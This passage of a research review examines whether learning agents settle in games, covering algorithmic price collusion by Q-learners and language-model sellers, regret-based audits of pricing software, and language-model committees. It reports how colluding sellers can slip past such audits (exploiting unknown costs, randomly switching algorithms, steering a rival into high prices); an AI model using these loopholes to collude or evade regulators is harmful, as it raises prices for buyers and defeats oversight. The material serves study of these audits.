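If 50 agents are all neighbours of one another, $T$ must exceed 24.5. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, $T$ need only exceed 1, however long the ring is. Below the threshold, agents in this game still settle, but they end up playing mostly heads or mostly tails, depending on where they began.

Part of the difference arises because an agent with 49 neighbours can earn far more than an agent with two. At either threshold, an agent whose neighbours all show heads also shows heads 88% of the time. If the agents earned the average over their neighbours instead of the total, the threshold would be one half in both networks.

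Hussain and Belardinelli studied competitive networks, where each pair of neighbours plays a game with random payoffs that are unrelated or negatively correlated. They found that the boundary between settling and not settling depends on the number of neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. When payoffs are unrelated and games have very many actions, the condition for settling becomes $T > \sqrt{e\,k}$. This is the threshold that Sanders and colleagues found for chaos among many players, with the number of neighbours in place of the number of opponents. The threshold is 2.3 for a ring and 11.5 for 50 fully connected agents.

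In simulations of 50 agents playing a variant of rock, paper, scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for convergence when the agents were connected in a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher rate. Simulations with random payoffs showed the same contrast, though some runs that Hussain and Belardinelli counted as failures may only have been slow to converge. Every agent in these simulations had the same number of neighbours. Real markets often have a few participants who deal with almost everyone, and the results don't show how much exploration such markets would need.

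### Who sets the learning rule

In self-play, both sides are copies of one program, so its developer can set the penalty, the step size and the schedule for all of them. The developer then usually freezes the trained program. Niemeijer's opponent had stopped learning before the match began, so its strategy couldn't cycle during play. This is the easy case for an auditor, because the strategy that passes a test is the same one people will face.

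A developer who controls only one player has less influence over whether play settles, but still has some. Suppose the penalty applies only to Row in ordinary matching pennies. In continuous time, play still spirals inwards, at about half the speed as when it applies to both players. If both players update in small steps, play spirals inwards only when Column's step size is below $\eta$. A rival that takes larger steps can therefore keep play from settling, and Row can't prevent this by taking smaller steps.

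When no one sets the learning rule for all the agents, each agent also has a reason to weaken its own penalty. In the version of matching pennies where Row can win 10, Row averages 0.57 at the resting point for $\eta = 1$. If Column stayed there, Row could earn 0.80 by always showing heads. But if both players drop their penalties, they circle again.

An advertising platform that supplies all the bidding software is in nearly the same position as a developer running self-play, so it could impose common settings. An exchange or marketplace open to anyone's agents can limit how often they act, but it normally can't see how they learn, let alone require them to explore.

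## Pricing algorithms: stable prices, many equilibria, and audits that assume none

No common developer imposes a learning rule on sellers in an open marketplace, but in simulations their pricing programs often settle on stable prices. Those prices are still hard to forecast because, under the theory of repeated games, the programs could settle almost anywhere, and identical programs settle at different prices in different runs.

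### The pricing game

In *Bertrand competition*, sellers set prices at the same moment and buyers then choose among them. Most research on pricing algorithms uses a version in which seller $i$ gets this share of the buyers:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The products are similar but not identical, so a seller who charges slightly more than its rivals loses only some of its customers. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing, and each unit costs the seller 1.

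Lee (2026) calculates in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that if the sellers meet only once, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47 with two sellers and 1.33 with four. The *monopoly price*, which maximizes the sellers' total profit, is 1.93 with two sellers and 2.05 with four. With four sellers, each earns 0.08 per period at the one-shot equilibrium and 0.20 at the monopoly price. Economists usually call it *algorithmic collusion* when programs reach prices above the one-shot equilibrium without any agreement.

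### The folk theorem

At the monopoly price, every seller is tempted to undercut. If three of the four charge 2.05, the fourth does best by charging about 1.60, which raises its profit from 0.201 to 0.355. But if the sellers meet every period, the others can respond. Suppose they all follow a *grim trigger* strategy, which means charging the monopoly price until somebody undercuts and the one-shot equilibrium price forever after. Undercutting then gains 0.154 once and loses 0.120 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of profit next period. Undercutting doesn't pay if

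$$0.120 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 0.154,$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.56. The same threat can sustain lower prices with less patience. A price of 1.70 needs a discount factor of only about 0.33.

The *folk theorem* generalizes this. As Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) state it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, if players are patient enough, a wide range of payoffs can arise in Nash equilibria of the repeated game, including outcomes that give every player more than the minimum the others can hold them to. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95, a common choice in these simulations, can therefore sustain any price between 1.33 and 2.05. Harsher threats, such as selling below cost, can sustain even prices above the monopoly level in equilibrium.

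### Two Q-learning sellers

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in the two-seller market. Each program chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' last prices, which gives 225 possible situations. For every situation $s$ and price $p$, it stores an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of its future discounted profit. After each period it updates the one estimate it has just tested:

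$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program earned, $s'$ is the new situation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and these trials die out over time. Once the trials stop and each program's choice in a given situation no longer changes, the last pair of prices determines the next. Since there are only 225 pairs, prices must either settle or repeat a cycle.

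Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. On average, prices ended 67% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly price, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between pairs. About 60% of the pairs settled on fixed prices and the rest cycled.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish each other for undercutting. When they forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to their earlier prices. The program that undercut lost more from the price war than it had gained. On this interpretation, the high prices are one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

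### Learned punishment or failed exploration

Abada and Lambin argued for a simpler explanation in 2023, that the programs stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Den Boer and colleagues showed in 2022 that strategies that don't punish price cuts, and are not in equilibrium, can also produce a price cut followed by a return to the earlier price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the punishment account by freezing their trained programs. They confirmed that a one-period undercut loses money in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price for one period, the rival nearly always cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut. They also matched each program with a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. When they paired programs from different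 runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level.

They then computed the best reply to each frozen program, allowing a seller to undercut for any number of periods. Switching to the best reply raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both programs were already playing best replies in only one of the 1,024 pairs. So the prices were stable, but the strategies were almost never an equilibrium, even of the repeated game. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs ended in equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the deviations each study checked, since the earlier test apparently covered only single-period changes. Their own programs also trained for a fixed time instead of until their strategies stopped changing. In five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the best reply still raised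 profit by 10.4%.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that failed exploration can produce high prices by itself. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and every program happens to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. That price then has a positive estimate while the others are still at zero, so the programs keep charging it and never learn what undercutting would earn. They can get locked into the competitive price in the same way. The proof shows that either outcome has a positive probability, but its lower bound counts only this one path, so it is a poor guide to how often lock-in happens. Chica and colleagues also describe learned estimates that amount to a grim trigger strategy, so Q-learning can in principle produce real punishment too.

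The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If a threat sustains the prices, they should hold even when a well-informed rival looks for a way to undercut them. If the prices depend on ignorance, they may collapse when one firm replaces its software.

### Different learners, different prices

Calvano and colleagues' programs took about a million periods to settle, which is more than a century at one price change an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cut this to 50,000 periods, or about six years, with *soft actor-critic*. This method uses neural networks, chooses from a continuous range of prices, and includes a reward for randomness in its objective, much as the regularized game-playing programs do. Frick switched off the randomness after training, and none of the 100 runs ended in a price cycle. But profits ranged from 10% to 60% of the way from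 the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly level. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in only 36% of tests, so most of these settled prices had no effective punishment behind them.

Soft actor-critic is an *off-policy* method: it can learn about the best strategy from records of other strategies' play. *On-policy* methods learn from what the current strategy does, and the evidence about them conflicts. Frick reports in a footnote that one popular on-policy method, proximal policy optimization, took profits more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that the same method moves towards the one-shot equilibrium. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), on-policy learning produced no collusion at any of 265 final checks in a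 simplified market, while Calvano and colleagues' update rule did. High prices without punishment might not count as collusion in that test, but the first two results conflict on the prices themselves, so knowing which method is used is evidently not enough to predict the price.

Even very simple pricing programs can arrive at different prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a proof that mean-based learners, discussed earlier in the context of first-price auctions, reach Nash prices when they compete. It also shows that programs that fit a faulty demand model and charge the price that is optimal under that model can end up with high prices, even without threats.

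### Who sees what, and when

Most simulated sellers change their prices simultaneously, which rarely happens in shops. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), Klein found in 2021 that Q-learners that take turns can learn *Edgeworth cycles*, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. The sawtooth in Overture's advertising auctions ran the other way, with bids rising gradually and then dropping sharply.

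Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, had two Q-learners update at random moments and varied how often they did so together. The effect depended on what the programs could see:

- Programs with no memory kept prices high only if they usually updated together. When both charge a low price, its estimated value sinks until both switch to the high price at about the same time and find that it pays. With independent timing, the first to switch loses its customers to a rival that is still cheap.
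- Programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update hardly colluded at all under independent timing.
- Programs that saw the rival's current price kept prices high whatever the timing.

The results for programs with memory come from only ten runs per setting, but they suggest a practical remedy: a platform could publish average prices instead of live ones. Regulators have sometimes done the opposite. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time once a day, and Conjeaud and colleagues report that most researchers link the rule to higher prices.

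The best-known field evidence also comes from petrol. In German areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, according to a study that Bichler and colleagues cite. We can't tell from the data which kind of learning or stability produced the rise.

### Four language models in one market

Sellers can now also hand their pricing to a language model. Lee tested this in the four-seller market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. Reasoning was off or at its minimum, so stronger models may price differently. Lee's instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention rivals' strategies or coordination. The models couldn't communicate. Each received the last 20 periods of prices, along with its own sales, profits and short notes.

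Lee ran every market 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50. In the table, a profit score of 0 means the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100 means the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | 19 of 20 |
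| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4 | 3 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers scored negative because in most runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers stopped buying, not because they competed fiercely. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had opened, and each seller earned less than half the one-shot equilibrium profit. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 would have multiplied its profit by about 16. The models' notes described the outcome at 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Grim trigger couldn't sustain it, because the punishment, a return to the one-shot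 equilibrium, would have made everyone better off.

Opening prices help explain the other results. Claude always opened at 2.50. Claude and Gemini adjusted actively for about 30 periods and then nearly stopped, so prices stayed roughly where they were at that point. GPT sellers kept moving towards their rivals' prices, and their rivals responded. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one.

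When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek made a clearly higher profit by charging six cents less on average (1.79 against 1.85). Gemini rarely retaliated once prices had settled. A regulator looking for the seller that led prices up would therefore identify the one that profited less.

Prices in the all-GPT markets never settled, but profits in the first half of a run still predicted quite well how profitable the rest would be. The ranking of runs by profit in periods 51 to 100 almost matched their ranking in periods 151 to 200, with a correlation of 0.96.

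The comparisons between markets are less certain. On Lee's main test, none of the seven effects of mixing models remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Lee also ran each market in two batches a day apart, and the average profit score for two Gemini and two GPT sellers rose from 5 in the first batch to 65 in the second.

### What equilibrium leaves open

The one-shot equilibrium predicts a price of 1.33 in all of Lee's markets, but average prices ranged from 1.41 to 2.62. Equilibria of the repeated game include nearly all of those prices, so they barely narrow the prediction. They do show that patient, well-informed sellers can keep a high price stable, and how patient those sellers must be. But the trained Q-learners show that a price can be stable without coming from any equilibrium.

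The price that emerges depends on the learning rule, opening prices, early experiments, timing and what each program can see. A forecaster therefore has to run the actual programs together many times and report the spread of results. Testing each program against copies of itself isn't enough, because mixed markets can behave differently. A market of two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored higher than a market of either model alone, while a market with one seller from each of four models scored far below the average of the four single-model markets.

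### Regret for each price

An auditor can avoid choosing among equilibria by asking whether a seller could have done better given what its rivals actually charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes this test as a legal standard. US courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find firms guilty of collusion, and pricing programs that learn separately leave no such evidence.

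Ordinary regret compares a seller's profit with that of the best single price. *Calibrated regret* is stricter. For each price the seller used, it asks how much the seller would have gained by charging some other price on all those occasions. If $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another, possibly the same one, and $u_t(p)$ is what price $p$ would have earned in round $t$, then calibrated regret is

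$$\max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big].$$

Hartline and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which a seller uses two prices. Buyers value each of two products at random between 0 and 1, and buy whichever leaves them better off, if either does. Seller 1's cost is 0.1 and Seller 2's is 0.2. At the one-shot equilibrium they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognize the quarter of buyers who value both products below 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The profits below are averages over all buyers.

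| Seller 1's prices | Profit from low-value buyers | Profit from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for the rest | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone, the best single price | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.52 for the rest | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned Seller 1 more than the prices it charged, so its ordinary regret isn't positive. Its gain from discounting to low-value buyers offsets its loss from overcharging the others. Calibrated regret measures the gain from replacing each price separately. Replacing 0.30 gains nothing, but replacing 0.66 with 0.52 gains 0.019 per buyer, or about 11% of Seller 1's profit.

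This measure holds rivals' prices fixed, so it gives the same result whether punishment or ignorance keeps prices high. A seller charging the monopoly price in the four-seller market has a regret of 0.154 per period in both cases. Hartline and colleagues deliberately treat the folk theorem's high-price equilibria as collusion. Their standard also fails a seller that simply prices badly, which they consider acceptable because good learning algorithms are easy to obtain.

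### What the test records and what passes

For each round, the seller records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability it had given to each possible price. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices, and these estimates are correct on average. If a program charges 0.50 with 2% probability, the auditor counts each sale at that price as 50 sales, to make up for the rounds in which the program charged something else.

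The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so it computes regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure. It then adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a chosen tolerance $r$.

The 2024 test requires the program to give every price some probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by making a pessimistic assumption about unused prices. The auditor assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did use, which is the most it could have sold, since raising a price never increases sales. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

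A pricing program that has completely settled is hard to audit. If it always charges the same price, its record has no data on lower prices, and the auditor has to assume that it would have sold to everybody at a lower price. Even a seller with a competitive price would usually fail the audit, unless it had kept experimenting with other prices.

The refined test is reliable, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, if the number of rounds is at least

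$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2.$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest of them, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the program gives to any price it uses. A truly low-regret seller then passes if its regret is at most $r$ under the pessimistic assumption, and a seller fails if its regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.01, an error probability of 5% and a minimum probability of 1%, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds, which would take more than five years at a thousand rounds per second.

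This many rounds is enough in the worst case, and fewer may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales. A program that experiments by giving each of the ten prices at least a 1% chance spends a tenth of its rounds on random prices, which could add up to 0.1 to its regret, ten times the tolerance. Experimenting less reduces this added regret but increases the amount of data the auditor needs.

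### How a high cost excuses a high price

An audit that allows for unknown costs can clear a seller whose prices are above equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners in the market from the two-price example, with the same costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the regulator's maximum allowed regret were 0.006, Seller 1 would fail if the regulator knew its true cost, but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

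When Seller 2 charges 0.65, the most profitable price for a Seller 1 with cost $c$ is about $(0.94 + c)/2$, which is 0.52 for a cost of 0.1 and 0.62 for a cost of 0.3. A price of 0.60 is therefore clearly too high for the real seller, whose cost is 0.1, but would be almost ideal if its cost were 0.3. The programs had the correct costs, and nobody told them to deceive anyone. To close the loophole, the regulator has to investigate costs separately or require software vendors to log the costs that sellers enter.

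### Estimating values from low regret

The search over plausible costs adapts a method from *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015). Economists often estimate what bidders are willing to pay by assuming that their bids are in equilibrium and working backwards. According to Hartline and colleagues, Nekipelov and colleagues instead assume only that advertisers have low regret and that the data show what other bids would have achieved.

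Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks in a week for an extra $50, while a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $30. If the advertiser has no regret about its bid, neither alternative would have left it better off, so a click must be worth at most $2.50 to it ($50/20) and at least $1.50 ($30/20). Allowing up to $10 of regret widens the range to between $1 and $3. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all compatible pairs of value and regret the *rationalizable set*.

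This method suits advertising markets in which bids never settle, but its estimate is a range that becomes less informative as the analyst allows more regret. Because the method uses ordinary regret, it may also miss ways that an advertiser who bids differently for different audiences could improve.

### What low regret cannot rule out

If every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, the record of play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint actions in which no seller would gain by replacing one of its actions with another every time it plays it. This is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium, but spending equal time on the six cells of Shapley's cycle still satisfies it, so play can cycle forever. An auditor could therefore certify both players without knowing whether either had settled.

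An audit's result also depends on which sellers the regulator tests. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which a seller has vanishing calibrated regret, yet its opponent still leads it into high prices. The opponent would fail the audit, so the regulator would need to test both sellers. An audit of ordinary regret would be a weaker safeguard because it can miss manipulation even when it covers both. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a fixed share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and the ordinary regret of both vanishes.

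Sellers can also pass the test while ignoring information that would have led them to charge less, since the test detects only what shows in their prices. The test also evaluates only one run of a program. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive algorithm, the seller passes, even though the next flip may pick the collusive one.

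## Groups of language-model agents: equilibrium play and repeatability

The language models in Lee's markets often failed to settle on steady prices, let alone on the one-shot equilibrium. People also use groups of language models to bid for resources, plan routes and debate policy. Anyone relying on such a group needs to know whether it tends towards an equilibrium, if the task has one, and whether a second run would end like the first.

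### How a model with fixed weights adapts

A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same while the model is in use, and the model retains nothing from one request to the next. For an agent to take account of earlier rounds, its software has to write them into the prompt, the text that the model receives before each decision. The agent's choices change as that text changes, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

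This blurs Hammond and colleagues' distinction between adaptive agents and agents with fixed parameters. The learning rule here is the model plus the software that records the history, so two developers who use the same model but record past rounds differently have built agents with different learning rules.

### Routes through a congested network

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, measured how much the record affects the agents' behavior. They replicated a 2009 laboratory experiment with people, using 18 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that chose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each route has one stretch with a fixed cost of 210 and another whose cost is 10 times the number of drivers on it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each driver's total cost is 300.

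A second version adds a free link that lets drivers use both congested stretches and avoid both fixed ones. A congested stretch costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it, so the link route is always cheaper than either original route. But when all the drivers take it, each pays 360, which is 60 more than before the link existed. Economists call this Braess's paradox.

The agents saw either the full transcript of their earlier exchanges or a short summary of each round. They saw either their payoffs or their regret, meaning how much more the best route would have earned them that round. They also saw either everyone's choices or only their own. The table gives the average number of drivers on the link route. In equilibrium, all 18 would take it.

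| What the record shows | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The people in the 2009 experiment averaged 14.8, and a standard no-regret rule averaged 13.9. The same model can therefore look much worse or clearly better than people at finding the equilibrium, depending on how its software records past play. Regret feedback strongly hints at the equilibrium, though, because a driver on the link route always sees a regret of zero. In this game, agents that play closer to equilibrium also pay more for their journeys.

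In the version with two routes, each route carried between about eight and ten drivers on average, whatever the record given to them included. But the split varied widely from round to round. With full transcripts, only about 15% of the 18 drivers were on the emptier route in a typical round, so about 15 drivers were on the other. With summaries, about 40% were on the emptier route, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

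Simultaneous moves can cause such overshooting even in a potential game like this one, as they did in the two-road congestion game. Suppose ten drivers took the first route and eight took the second. Each of the ten could save 10 by switching alone. If all ten switch, all 18 drivers are on the second route, where each pays 390 and has a reason to switch back.

After reading the agents' reasoning, Goodyear and colleagues suspect that agents with full transcripts often looked only at the previous round, which would worsen the overshooting. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they tested only one model on one small network.

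### Agents that do better than equilibrium

Agents can also miss the equilibrium by cooperating. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In one, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. In the other, *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

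In one Cournot game, each of two firms earned $x(15 - X)$, where $x$ was its own output and $X$ the total. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers made one firm overproduce, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 once the first had cut back. Cooperation broke down towards the end. One agent produced 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

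It's unclear how much of this cooperation the agents would have chosen without instructions. In the bidding game, their prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain if everyone bid less. It also set low bids as the goal and included an instruction to punish opponents who exploited them. Their cooperation in this game shows only that they can carry out a cooperative plan they are given.

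Agents told to maximize only their current-round profit moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total profit over many rounds, without the hint, changed their actions slowly, and their play depended on their random opening moves. When the prompt didn't mention how long the game would last, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play. Predicting the agents' behavior therefore requires knowing the prompt as well as the game and the model.

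In larger groups, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total determines everyone's payoff. In the routing game, however, agents played more steadily when they saw less of what others did. This may be because agents need to know who did what to reward or punish others, but not to find the best route.

### Learning to predict one another

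In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that agents that reason in a certain way approach equilibrium without special training. The proof builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about repeated games. In their theorem, each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the opponent might be using, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them.

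The theorem's main condition, called a *grain of truth*, is that no player assigns zero probability to something that can happen. Each player's forecasts then become accurate over time, and players who best respond to accurate forecasts are close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Forecasts can become accurate even when the opponent is also learning, because players try to learn the opponent's whole strategy. That strategy is fixed from the start and includes how the opponent reacts and learns. Fictitious play instead assumes that the opponent plays a fixed mixture of actions, an assumption that is always wrong in Shapley's game.

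In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that rational players sometimes can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. They considered games like matching pennies in which players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose Column, who wins when the pennies differ, could tell that Row was about to show heads. Column would show tails, Row would foresee this and show tails too, and the cycle would continue. Accurate predictions are therefore possible only if both players randomize. But a rational player randomizes only when both actions look equally good, and small unknown differences in payoffs make an exact tie practically impossible. So the players choose definite actions, and their predictions keep going wrong.

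John Nachbar found a related conflict in 1997. Players often can't keep a grain of truth in their beliefs and also respond optimally after every conceivable history. In 2022 Thomas Norman showed that it is enough to predict and respond well along the path that play takes, except in a class of games called MM*. Kang uses Norman's solution and excludes MM* games.

In an MM* game, a player who reveals an action in advance, and whose opponents then respond in their own interest, gets less than the lowest payoff those opponents could force by trying only to hurt the player. In Shapley's game, for example, a player who reveals an action gets nothing, while an opponent trying only to do harm can't push the player's average below 1/3. Matching pennies is also an MM* game. So the theorem doesn't apply to Shapley's game, which first showed that learning could fail, or to the games behind Foster and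 Young's objection.

### What the proof assumes

Language models' answers involve chance, so the models don't reliably pick the best response to their beliefs. Kang's main addition is to assume that they use *posterior sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent, with probability equal to its belief in that hypothesis, and plays a best response to it.

This costs the agent little once it is fairly sure of its opponent. If it gives hypothesis $g$ a probability of $p(g)$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss compared with a true best response is at most

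$$D = 1 - \sum_g p(g)^2,$$

which is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.

The convergence result for these agents rests on the following assumptions:

- The same game repeats indefinitely, and every agent sees all the actions.
- Each agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, and the opponent's true strategy is on it.
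- The evidence eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a different response.
- The agent carries out the long-term plan that it selects.
- The game is not MM*.

An extension covers agents that don't know their own payoffs at first and learn them from noisy results.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. An opponent's strategy includes the way it learns, so the list has to contain the opponent's complete learning procedure. If a company changed its agent's prompt or switched to a newer model halfway through, the assumption would hold only if its rivals had already listed a strategy that included that change.

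Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives no upper limit on how long convergence takes and doesn't identify which equilibrium to expect. The repeated game usually has a great many equilibria, by the folk theorem.

### Five test games

Kang tested the theory with two copies of an open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games. All of them have a pure equilibrium, so none is the kind of game in which learning usually fails:

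- the opera-and-football game
- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a game in which two firms choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war
- a game between a helper and a recipient who may work or shirk
- a game in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang ran it 20 times with each of three methods for choosing actions. In the simplest, the model named its action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, the model predicted the opponent's next action and then responded. In the third, it picked a likely strategy for the opponent from a list, and software simulated possible replies to find the best one. The table covers rounds 190 to 200.

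| Method | Rounds with equilibrium actions | Rounds that follow a suggested cooperative pattern | The same, with payoffs unknown at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an action | 100% in four games, 0% in the quality game | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Sample a strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is lenient because it counts cooperative actions as well as one-shot equilibrium actions, so both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

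The other two columns are more informative, because they show that agents need to plan ahead to sustain cooperation. But the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect the other to follow it, so Kang treats the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a particular equilibrium once they have favourable beliefs. The experiment doesn't show that agents from different companies would find one on their own.

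### Committees that repeat exactly and still disagree

Many groups of language models discuss a question and recommend an answer rather than play a game. Developers often expect such committees to be more reliable than a single model, because the members can correct each other's mistakes. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested whether small differences fade or grow during the discussion.

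Each committee had five agents and ran for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, with two scenarios per topic and three policy options per scenario. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the members' positions and the last 15 arguments. It then wrote its own argument and divided its support among the three options.

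Shimao and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor of their own. They fixed every source of randomness and had the model always choose its highest-scoring next word. Repeated runs were identical.

The researchers then changed only the wording or formatting of each scenario. Each had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings by an AI and nine with different formatting. The researchers checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. Committees that read different versions still drifted apart in almost every scenario and often recommended different options.

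Shimao and colleagues measure this by *decision fragility*, the share of versions that don't lead to the most common recommendation. At a fragility of 0.6, eight of the 20 versions lead to that recommendation. Fragility was especially high in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate.

Rewording still changed some decisions when the five agents each gave one independent judgment without discussion, so the discussion wasn't the only cause. Rewording usually changed fewer decisions than it did with discussion, particularly in the most fragile scenarios, but there were exceptions.

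### Divergence in commercial models

Most developers use models on a provider's hardware, which they can't control. Shimao and colleagues therefore also ran committees on commercial models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They repeated each run about 20 times with identical wording and set the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero, but the runs still differed.

To measure how fast the runs separated, the researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and calculated the average distance $D(t)$ between runs in these averages. They then fitted a straight line to $\ln D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20. If the slope is $\lambda$, the fitted distance grows by a factor of $e^{17\lambda}$ from round 3 to round 20. The table converts the slopes they report for one health scenario into these growth factors.

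| Committee | Slope per round | Growth over 17 rounds | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
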